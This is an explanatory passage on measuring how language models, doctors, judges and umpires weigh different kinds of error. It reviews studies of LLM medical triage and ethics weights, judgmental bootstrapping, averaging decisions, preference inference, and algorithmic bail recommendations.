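OpenAI and DeepSeek have since replaced GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with stronger models. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones in July, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave the models vignettes, or short written case descriptions, and asked whether the patient should go to an emergency department immediately. A false positive here means sending someone who does not need emergency care.

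The vignettes came from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI. The service had recognised only 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. By default, the newer models recognised 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The emergency figures are less precise than they look because the 64 emergency cases probably represent only four medical situations. Each vignette appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex.

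ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model whose stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the service's poor record to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

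A high threshold cannot fully explain the missed emergencies, though. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, a rule based on GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than the service did. According to the fitted ratios, all the models also weighted missed emergencies more heavily than unnecessary referrals by default. The service's instructions to the model, which OpenAI has not disclosed, may have contributed to the missed emergencies.

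Newer models followed stated costs better than those in the May study, but not uniformly. The researchers tried cost ratios from 0.01 to 100. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning, as did the DeepSeek models when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not enough, especially at the extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded without reasoning. Across models and instructions, a single fitted ratio generally explained 80% to 100% of decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so even these results no longer describe the best systems available.

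Most of the models' stated probabilities were also inaccurate, although they ranked patients well. Suppose a hospital wants a ratio of 5, which means referring patients with a risk of 17% or more. If only 17% of the patients to whom a model assigns 30% are emergencies, the hospital should set the model's threshold at 30%. An analyst who treated the stated probabilities as accurate would then infer a ratio of 2.3, even though the referrals matched the hospital's intended ratio. Yamin and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold using a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed.

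### Training small models to notice a missing cost

Some hospitals and companies have to run a small model themselves because they cannot send their data to a large one elsewhere. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, reported in October that six small models often made decisions that were inconsistent with the probabilities they stated. The researchers wrote cases from records in 20 public datasets on medicine, finance, education and other fields. In one case, the model decides whether to recommend support for a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should recommend support whenever the risk of dropping out is above 9.1%.

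For each case, the researchers first asked the model for a probability without mentioning costs. They then trained it to repeat that probability and choose the best action given the costs. They also trained versions to recognise when a cost was missing. In the student's case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to state a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

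The table compares the models before and after training when they gave short answers without written reasoning. The ranges are across the six models.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in stated probability once costs appeared, beyond random variation | 16–24 points | 2–12 points |
| Correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which | 11–43% | 85–99.7% |
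| Also made the right decision when no cost was missing | At most 30% | 78–94% |

Before training, a quarter to a half of the decisions in complete cases contradicted the probability in the same answer. Training reduced these contradictions, and the improvement carried over to subjects the models had not seen, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers left a whole type of presentation, such as betting and trading, out of training, the error rate on it was still 16% to 43%. Versions trained to work through the calculation in writing did better, and three of the larger models made mistakes in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar presentations.

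A model that both checked for missing costs and made decisions made worse decisions than one that only made decisions. The researchers therefore used one trained model to check for missing costs and passed complete cases to another. Together, the two models gave entirely correct responses in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six model sizes. This is good evidence that small models can learn to apply a cost that somebody else has chosen, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are right, because the researchers trained each model on its own estimates rather than on real outcomes.

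The first row of the table also affects the interpretation of the earlier studies. If mentioning costs changes a model's stated probability by 16 points or more, an analyst who uses the original probability will mistake some of that change for a change in values. The large models in the May study also shifted in this way, but by less.

### Fifty dilemmas and four principles

Many medical decisions involve more than two kinds of error. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore infers weights for four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Its test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want intensive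 care to continue, but several clinicians think the treatment has become disproportionate.

The researchers labelled each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each principle, and scored these labels +1, −1 and 0. They then used a logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the choices. Twenty-five American doctors answered every case once. Twelve models answered each case ten times in January 2026, and the researchers tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The table shows the weights as percentages:

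| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors, pooled | 44 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 36 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 33 | 21 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 22 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19 | 67 | 6 | 8 |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17 | 27 | 16 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 46 | 16 | 26 |
| Sonar Pro | 13 | 16 | 32 | 39 |
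| GLM 4.6 | 11 | 52 | 15 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 43 | 9 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 59 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 69 | 13 | 6 |

These percentages exaggerate how differently the doctors and models would choose. Converted back to the regression's scale, GPT-5.2's weights of 68% for beneficence and 6% for autonomy give a 78% chance of choosing beneficence when one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and nothing else is at stake. But GPT-5.2 usually gave the same answer all ten times, so the four weights describe a general tendency and leave much of what decides each case unexplained.

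The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on cases that divided the doctors. But asking one model ten times is more like asking one doctor ten times than asking 25 doctors once, and nobody tested how often a doctor would repeat an answer. Judging by their weights, different models disagreed about as much as different doctors did, but a patient who consults only one model would not see that disagreement.

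Chandak and colleagues conclude that eight of the original 12 models fell within the range of the individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy much less weight than the doctors as a group. Four more models were probably outside the range according to a second statistical method. The doctors' weights on autonomy ranged widely, from 17% to 81%, but some of that spread is chance. Only 11 of the 25 doctors had weights that the test could distinguish from equal weights on all four principles.

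The labels add more uncertainty. When eight doctors labelled the options again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new labels, the top principle stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of principles for two. The ranking of models by their distance from the doctors was more stable. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and was also one of the models tested, which may complicate the results, although doctors rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited nearly half of those they kept.

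Unlike the Yamin studies, VALUEPRISM did not ask for probabilities, so differences in belief could again look like differences in values. For example, some doctors may have chosen comfort care for the premature baby because they expected a worse disability than their colleagues did.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol gave a different majority answer from GPT-5.2 in six of the 50 cases. It put twice as much weight on autonomy as GPT-5.2 and fell just within the doctors' range. A measurement of one version may therefore not hold for the next.

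### High and low blood sugar

A model can agree well with experts overall and still weigh particular risks differently. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare pairs of invented patients with type 1 diabetes, using summaries of their blood sugar readings. They turned the answers into a ranking and compared it with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score based on clinicians' judgements of how bad different levels of blood sugar are.

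Newer models' rankings correlated more strongly with the index than older models' rankings did. But when the researchers varied the summaries, some models weighed slightly low and slightly high blood sugar differently from the index. A high overall correlation can hide such differences because in many pairs one patient's readings are much worse in every respect, so any sensible weighting gives the same answer.

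### What people decide and what they think is right

Measuring how a model weighs outcomes does not settle whose weighting it should use. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency. His doctor, his parents and his insurer may disagree about whether he should receive growth hormone, even if they agree on how much height he would gain. The paper shows that a user could instruct GPT-4 to take any of the three perspectives.

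Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who also worked on VALUEPRISM and the blood sugar study, wants to collect evidence on such disagreements internationally. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes a large study of clinical decisions by both professionals and the public. It would record what people actually decide (descriptive decisions) and what they think the decision should be (normative decisions). Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes the project as under way, with plans to compare models with communities in rural India and in Chinese and American cities.

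A forerunner, *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), used triage choices between pairs of patients to measure how closely a model matched a chosen set of human decisions and how much the match could be improved. The paper argues that no single set of triage decisions can serve as the standard everywhere, because values depend on context.

Recording both what doctors do and what they think they should do would help to separate their values from outside pressures such as fear of blame. If a doctor orders a scan but believes that the patient does not need one, the doctor's answer about what should be done would reveal the conflict. Researchers would still need to check these answers against actual decisions, since people can be poor at describing their own trade-offs, as the tuberculosis study in Rwanda suggested.

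According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane and others have also proposed labels that would show users which values a medical AI tool favours, such as saving money or treating aggressively. Basu's pilot suggests that one label per model would be too simple. GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive treatment for the heart patient than for the cancer patient, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rating was the same for both.

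### Vignettes and recorded practice

Vignettes solve some of the problems with hospital records. Every doctor and model gets the same facts, so private information cannot explain their disagreements, and researchers can change one detail at a time. But a vignette's author has already chosen the relevant facts. In the heart attack study, doctors seemed to overlook warning signs scattered through old laboratory results. A vignette that puts those signs in one paragraph would not reveal that mistake.

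The doctors in the VALUEPRISM study also faced no consequences for their answers. They worked through 50 cases in about an hour, without pay, and could not consult a colleague, talk to the family or try a treatment for a few days. Without blame or financial incentives, their answers may be closer to their personal values, but they are a weaker guide to what the doctors do at work. Because the cases were invented, researchers also cannot learn whether the chosen treatment would have helped.

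Vignettes also cannot show how often doctors face each kind of case. A model that differs from doctors only in rare dilemmas may change few decisions, while a small difference in a common decision could affect thousands of patients. Neither VALUEPRISM nor the Yamin studies compared a model's recommendations with what doctors did for the same real patients.

The gap between a test and practice is smaller for a language model in one way, because it receives text in both. But a product adds hidden instructions, earlier messages and safeguards, and a doctor may overrule its advice. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues could not test the version of ChatGPT Health that had missed half the emergencies because it was no longer available, so they compared its published answers with those of the model it reportedly used.

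## Whether AI should imitate, average or correct human decisions

Suppose a hospital has worked out an error-cost ratio for each of its 50 doctors and now wants software that recommends when to treat. The software could imitate one respected doctor, or average all 50 so that no one doctor's habits decide the result. It could also correct the doctors by combining the weights they put on the two errors with better estimates of risk. Or the hospital could set the records aside and ask people directly how to weigh the errors. The best choice depends largely on why the doctors differ, because averaging removes noise but not mistakes that all the doctors make.

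### Copies that outperform the original

In 1970 the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a formula imitating an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. He studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas were usually right more often than the psychologists they imitated. Researchers call this technique judgmental bootstrapping.

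A formula that imitates a person's decisions can be more accurate than the person because it always gives the same answer to the same scores, while a person gets tired or distracted. If everything the formula leaves out is noise, the person's correlation with the truth equals the formula's correlation with the truth multiplied by the correlation between the person's answers and the formula's. If those two correlations are 0.5 and 0.8, the person's correlation with the truth is 0.4, compared with the formula's 0.5. But if the person also uses information the formula lacks, such as a patient's manner, the formula discards that along with the noise, and the person may do better.

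Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, collected results like Goldberg's in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Two of the comparisons appear below, as average correlations with the truth. In the second, an admissions committee predicted how professors would later rate graduate students.

| Method | Psychosis or neurosis | Professors' later ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
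| Human judges | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formula copying the judges | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Formula with random weights | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Formula fitted to true outcomes | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The random weights varied in size but always had a sensible sign, so better grades, for instance, never counted against an applicant. They did about as well as the copies in the first comparison and much better in the second. The copies' advantage over the judges therefore seems to come from consistency, not from any special skill in weighing the evidence. Fitting the formula to true outcomes worked best for the patients but not for the students, where there were few cases to learn from. The case for copying is strongest where nobody can observe the right answer, as with refugee claims.

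Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ran a similar comparison on bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The less skilled judges did worse than this model, so their departures from their usual practice seem to have been mostly noise, as in New York City. The most skilled judges did better than the model, which suggests that they were using relevant private information. Replacing every judge with a model that imitates them would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

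Software that imitates human decisions also reproduces the goals that shaped them. Software trained on the British loan examiners' decisions would continue to avoid early defaults, as the examiners' bonuses encouraged, even after the company changed the bonuses.

### Averaging many people

The criminologist Hannah Laqueur and the law professor Ryan Copus have proposed a method they call synthetic crowdsourcing, using California's parole hearings as their example. They would train a model on many past decisions by different commissioners and remove the influence of factors that should not matter, such as which commissioner heard the case. The model's prediction would then approximate what the commissioners would decide as a group. A commissioner could use it as advice, and the board could review decisions that differ greatly from it.

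The best argument for averaging a parole board's past decisions is that a prisoner's freedom should not depend on which members are on duty. Averaging also needs no outcome data, so it avoids the selective labels problem, and it keeps the board's own view of how serious each of the two errors is. A board might accept advice based on its own past decisions more readily than a formula from outside.

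But the average decision is only as good as the group that makes it. Suppose five doctors all treat patients whose estimated risk of disease is 10% or more. If a patient's true risk is 8%, the right decision by the doctors' own values is not to treat.

| | Doctors' estimates | Doctors who treat | Average estimate | Decision based on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 4%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% | 2 of 5 | 8% | Leave |
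| Noise, and everyone doubles the risk | 8%, 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% | 4 of 5 | 16% | Treat |

Averaging corrects two doctors' mistakes in the first row. In the second row, it replaces the only correct decision with a wrong one, raising the patient's chance of unnecessary treatment from 80% to 100%. More generally, if each person's estimate has a shared bias of b and independent noise with a standard deviation of s, the expected squared error of an average of n people is b² + s²/n. If b is 4 points and s is 8 points, this error falls from 80 for one person to 20 for 16 people, but it stays above 16 however many people are included.

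Laqueur and Copus later found signs of a large shared error in a different parole system. They estimated that New York's board could have more than doubled its release rate, without raising the arrest rate among those released, if it had chosen people by predicted risk. A model of the board's collective judgement would have reproduced most of this error and made it more consistently. Discarding the decisions furthest from the consensus, as in the intensive care study, also leaves shared errors in place.

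Radiologists with the same values should diagnose pneumonia at different rates if they differ in skill, so their average diagnosis rate is a poor target for software whose skill differs from theirs. It would be better to average the error costs implied by their decisions and apply the result to the software's own estimates of risk. Even then, the result depends on whether thresholds or cost ratios are averaged. Suppose three doctors have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 60%, which correspond to error-cost ratios of 19, 9 and 0.67. The average threshold is 25%, which implies a ratio of 3, but the average of the ratios is 9.6. The median avoids this problem because it picks the doctor with a threshold of 10% and a ratio of 9 on either scale.

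### Correcting beliefs and keeping values

A patient might reasonably want a doctor's concern about missed cases without the doctor's errors in judging risk. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that most software trained on human behaviour is not designed to separate the two. Such software predicts what people do, although its users want to know what people prefer or know. The paper calls recovering the mental state from the behaviour an inversion problem and compares it to sonar, which records how long sound takes to return. A submarine commander needs the physics of sound in water to turn those times into distances.

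Their main illustration is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats. The owner likes crisps but buys only small bags to limit how much she eats. Because the crisps always run out, the pantry orders larger bags, and she eats more than she wants to. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues make the same complaint in *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) about algorithms that treat biased choices as users' preferences.

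A radiologist's reading of an X-ray can fall short of what their full expertise would support. According to studies that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. Software that imitates radiologists typically doesn't record how long they had been working, so it learns from the readings they made when tired as well as those they made when fresh. In baseball, the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires call is shorter, wider and rounded. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the wrong shape, however many calls the data included.

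Some of this is fixable. If the records included hours worked, a model could predict how each radiologist would have read the X-ray when fresh. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest comparing quick reactions with slower, more deliberate ones. Another of their suggestions is to survey a small sample of people to learn how behaviour relates to what they want, then apply the result to a much larger set of records. But even a rested radiologist has biases, and doing better than the least biased behaviour in the data requires a mathematical model of the bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say they know of no formal techniques yet that combine psychology and machine learning in this way. They have little direct evidence of the harm done by software that automates expertise, though they think it may be substantial.

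Trying to correct a decision-maker's beliefs can also do harm if values are mistaken for errors. Suppose a doctor treats 1,000 patients whose risks of a disease are between 10% and 20%. Of these, 150 have the disease, so 850 treatments are unnecessary. If she believes every risk is twice what it is, and considers a missed case 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, then missing all 150 cases would be as bad as 600 unnecessary treatments. Software that corrected her beliefs would leave the patients untreated and, by her own values, save the equivalent of 250 unnecessary treatments. But if her beliefs are accurate and she considers a missed case 9 times as bad, missing the 150 cases would be as bad as 1,350 unnecessary treatments. The same "correction" would then do net harm equivalent to 500 unnecessary treatments, by her values, while appearing to make her more rational.

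### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of behavioural data can show which of these doctors one is observing. Their paper, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, divides an explanation of behaviour into what the person values and the procedure that turns those values into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if applying the procedure to the values produces the behaviour.

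Many explanations always fit. The table gives four for a doctor who treats everyone with a true risk of 10% or more:

| What the doctor values | How the doctor acts on it |
| --- | --- |
| A missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment | Judges risk accurately and chooses the best action |
| A missed case is four times as bad | Doubles every risk, then chooses the action that seems best |
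| The exact opposite of the first doctor's values | Judges risk accurately and always chooses the worst action |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed habit |

These explanations imply the same decision for every patient the doctor could ever see, so more records cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out the last two, silly as they seem, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the explanation.

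A preference for simplicity could favour silly explanations of a doctor's behaviour over the sensible one. Any explanation that fits is enough to work out the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Adding a short instruction to that program, such as "the doctor values nothing and does this anyway", turns it into a silly explanation. Such explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation of any kind. The sensible one is probably longer, because it has to specify the doctor's biases separately from her values.

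They conclude that an observer must add what they call normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, because these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This is no reason to give up, since people make such assumptions about one another all the time. For example, nobody seriously suspects a doctor of trying to harm her patients and failing. But software cannot learn to distinguish values from mistakes just by watching more doctors.

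Outcome data narrow the choice when combined with an assumption about which facts affect the costs of errors, as in Rambachan's test of New York judges. But they do not distinguish between the first two doctors in the table, because both treat the same patients and get the same results.

An experiment might distinguish a doctor who doubles the patient's risk from one who estimates it correctly but considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the hospital shows both doctors a reliable estimate of each patient's risk, the first should stop treating patients whose risk is between 10% and 20%, while the second should continue. This works only if the doctors believe the estimate and consider it complete. A doctor who thinks the calculator has overlooked something might continue for that reason.

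Kleinberg and Mullainathan also make a normative assumption. They define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. This definition is sensible for choices about eating crisps, but less obviously right for a patient who calmly decides in advance to refuse a treatment and then asks for it when in pain. Someone has to decide which of the patient's choices counts, and they cannot do so from a psychological model of the patient.

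### Asking for the weights

If values cannot be inferred from old records without assumptions, a hospital or court could ask its experts for them. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) propose letting the software choose the cases that an expert decides. To find the risk above which a doctor treats, the software starts with a patient at 50% risk. If the doctor would treat, the threshold must be lower, so the software next shows a patient at 25%, and it keeps halving the possible range this way. Five answers are enough to locate the threshold to within 1.6 percentage points. Laidlaw and Russell's method, which has to take cases as they come, needed 185 decisions to get within two points.

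The shortcut assumes that the software has the true risk of each case and that the expert never makes a mistake. For inconsistent experts, or groups who disagree, the software presents several cases with similar risks and takes a vote, moving on once the result is statistically clear. Majority voting finds the group's median threshold, so no member can gain by misreporting their own. If the software used the mean, a member could exaggerate their threshold to pull the result in their direction.

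Robertson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated experts. In one test, on breast tumour records, each simulated expert could use only some of the 30 measurements. After 15 questions, the estimated threshold was off by 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 17 to 19 points for ordinary inverse decision theory. Real people may be less orderly, and Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reproduce human bias. A doctor who estimates every risk at twice its true value would still give misleading answers unless the software displayed the risk next to each case.

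Asking people how they weigh the two errors also requires deciding whom to ask. When one patient bears the consequences of both errors, that patient has the strongest claim to set the weights. The doctor has seen many missed cases and many unnecessary treatments, so can better describe what each is like, but that does not entitle the doctor to decide how much the patient should mind. With an infectious disease, other people bear some of the consequences of a missed case, so they have a claim too.

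In lending and bail, the two kinds of error harm different people. The ratio inferred from a lender's decisions includes only the profit lost by wrongly refusing an applicant, not what the loan would have meant to the applicant. In bail, a defendant cares more about needless detention, while a possible victim cares more about a needless risk of crime. If judges set the weights, neither side decides its own case, but judges have their own interests, because the public is more likely to blame them for a released defendant's crime than for a harmless person's month in jail.

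The law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to get round this by asking the same people to imagine both positions. In a survey for *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), respondents chose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson call this Rawlsian cost-benefit analysis, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

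Analysts can turn such answers into a threshold. Suppose someone considers an assault ten times as bad as a short stay in jail. Jail harms even a defendant who would have committed the assault, so a needless detention adds 1 unit of harm and a mistaken release adds 10 − 1 = 9. The error-cost ratio is 9, and detention is worthwhile only if the risk of an assault during that stay is at least 10%. If a longer stay is as bad as the assault, the threshold is 100%, and no prediction could justify the longer stay.

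The respondents considered even short stays in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that a defendant would have to pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention, and that no existing risk assessment tool could identify such people. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Pennsylvania magistrates' typical ratios of about 9 and 20. Either the magistrates' values differ greatly from the public's, or the implied weights reflect something else, such as exaggerated beliefs about what cash bail achieves.

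Many respondents have never been in jail or suffered a serious crime, so they have to guess what each is like. The survey's choices also leave out some effects on others, including the effects of detention on a defendant's children and the fear a crime causes among neighbours. But people can inspect the survey's assumptions, and a legislature that disagreed with the resulting ratio could choose another. If the weights were implicit in a model of past decisions, people might not know there were any to dispute.

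### Judges and risk scores

A court that has chosen its weights can use them to determine whether a judge or a risk score should decide. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a formula based on the defendant's age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. Judges saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from interim data, so the results are provisional.

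A false positive here is setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it. Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem when comparing judges with and without the score. Suppose judges without the score release 750 of 1,000 defendants, and 600 of these are not arrested again. Judges with the score release 740 of another 1,000, and 595 are not arrested again. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would not be arrested again if released, so judges with the score must have set bail for five more of them. They also made five fewer false negatives, because the number of released defendants who were arrested again fell from 150 to 145.

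In the trial, seeing the score made no significant difference to either error. Judges agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but still went against it in about a quarter of cases.

Comparing the judges with the score alone is harder, because the score never made the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, then looked for the cost ratios at which the judges would be better than even its best possible result. The figures for missed court dates and violent crime come from a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). That version reports the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the inverse of the error-cost ratio.

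| Feared outcome | Judges are preferable if a false positive is at least this many times as bad as a false negative | Equivalent error-cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed court date | 1.63 | 0.61 or less |
| New arrest | 1.78 | 0.56 or less |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 0.35 | 2.9 or less |

At all other ratios between 0.01 and 100, the results were inconclusive, and the score was never clearly preferable. The results for new arrests were also inconclusive at every ratio among women and among white defendants.

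The decision therefore depends on whose values the court adopts. Someone who agrees with Stevenson and Mayson's respondents about the harm of jail would probably have a low ratio and prefer the judges. The Pennsylvania ratios of 9 and 20 would leave the choice open. Several of the ratios implied for other counties in Bushway and Gelbach's study, between 0.4 and 0.8, would favour the judges.

The trial is limited evidence about how well the formula predicts, because the formula was also harsher than the judges. In cases where judges did not see its recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judges set it 25% of the time. A harsher rule will make more false positives even if it predicts well, and someone who especially dislikes false positives will prefer the more lenient judges. The same scores might do better with a higher cutoff for recommending cash bail.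 Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to the language model Llama 3 and found it harsher than the judges. A prompt that stated a cost ratio, like those in the triage study, might have changed that, and Llama 3 is several generations old.

Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in severity by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to detain more people would do exactly as well as the algorithm, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky would do better or worse, depending on her skill. The researchers used much the same method as Arnold and colleagues had used in New York to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

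In a study of bail decisions, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so a judge's special concern about one of these outcomes does not explain the poor overrides.

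Keeping a judge's release rate unchanged is a practical way to correct her predictions while respecting her severity. It doesn't preserve her values exactly, because the best release rate for a given error-cost ratio depends on predictive skill.

The best policy might be to let the skilled judges override the algorithm and to restrict the other judges' power to do so. Identifying the skilled judges is difficult because the two groups had similar demographics, politics and experience, although the less skilled judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the less skilled judges to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime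 while on release. Averaging all the judges' decisions would have mixed the skilled minority's private information with these reactions.

### When the software changes the weights

People who build software from past decisions assume that decision-makers will give each kind of error the same weight once the software is in use. Professional tennis offers a test, because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where each ball lands to within a few millimetres. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call, and if Hawk-Eye showed the call was wrong, the crowd saw the correction on a large screen. Calling a ball "out" stops play, so it corresponds to acting. A false positive is calling a ball out when it was in, and a false negative is letting play continue when it was out.

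The two mistakes have different consequences for the umpire. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was out, the point is usually over. If it shows that a ball called out was in, play has already stopped, and the umpire has to decide in front of everyone whether to replay the point or award it.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' initial calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 with it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points with review. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The officials appear to have become more reluctant to call a ball "out" by mistake, which is the more awkward error to remedy. After a correction, they also shifted their later close calls in the same match away from that kind of mistake, especially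 after a mistaken "out".

Earlier versions of the study used the change in umpires' calls to estimate how much more they cared about mistaken "out" calls under review. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (February 2024) reported in its abstract that they cared twice as much. A year later, the abstract of a revised version by Almog and colleagues put the increase at 37%. An umpire who originally considered mistaken "in" and "out" calls equally bad would have called a ball out when the chance that it was out reached 50%. The first estimate would raise that threshold to 67%, and the second to 58%. The main text of the 2026 version gives no such estimate. The umpires' calls are the same in every version, so the difference must come largely from how the researchers modelled them.

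Changed values may not be the whole explanation either. Without review, officials made 8.3 mistaken "out" calls and 5.6 mistaken "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. With review, the two rates were almost equal, at 6.3 and 6.2. Officials who learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out would also have started calling fewer out. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate learning from embarrassment or from the wish to avoid an argument. Nearly all the matches with review were also played later than those without it. When the researchers looked only at tournaments with both kinds of match, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant.

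A similar change in a hospital or court would make weights inferred from past decisions a poor guide. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reports Almog's suggestion that bail judges might release fewer people if they expect an algorithm to overrule risky releases. Recommendations can also make judges more lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with the recommendation changing the cost of the decision, perhaps because a judge who followed it can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

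Updating the software with newer records would not solve this problem, because the software would have influenced some of the decisions in them. Suppose it recommends treatment at a risk of 10%, and doctors who used to wait until 15% start to comply because ignoring the recommendation would look bad if the patient became ill. An analyst would then find a threshold of 10% in the new records and might conclude that the software had always matched the doctors' values. To avoid this, a hospital could have doctors decide some cases before they see the recommendation. The software might still influence those decisions, since the tennis officials seem to have changed their calls just because they knew Hawk-Eye might check them afterwards.
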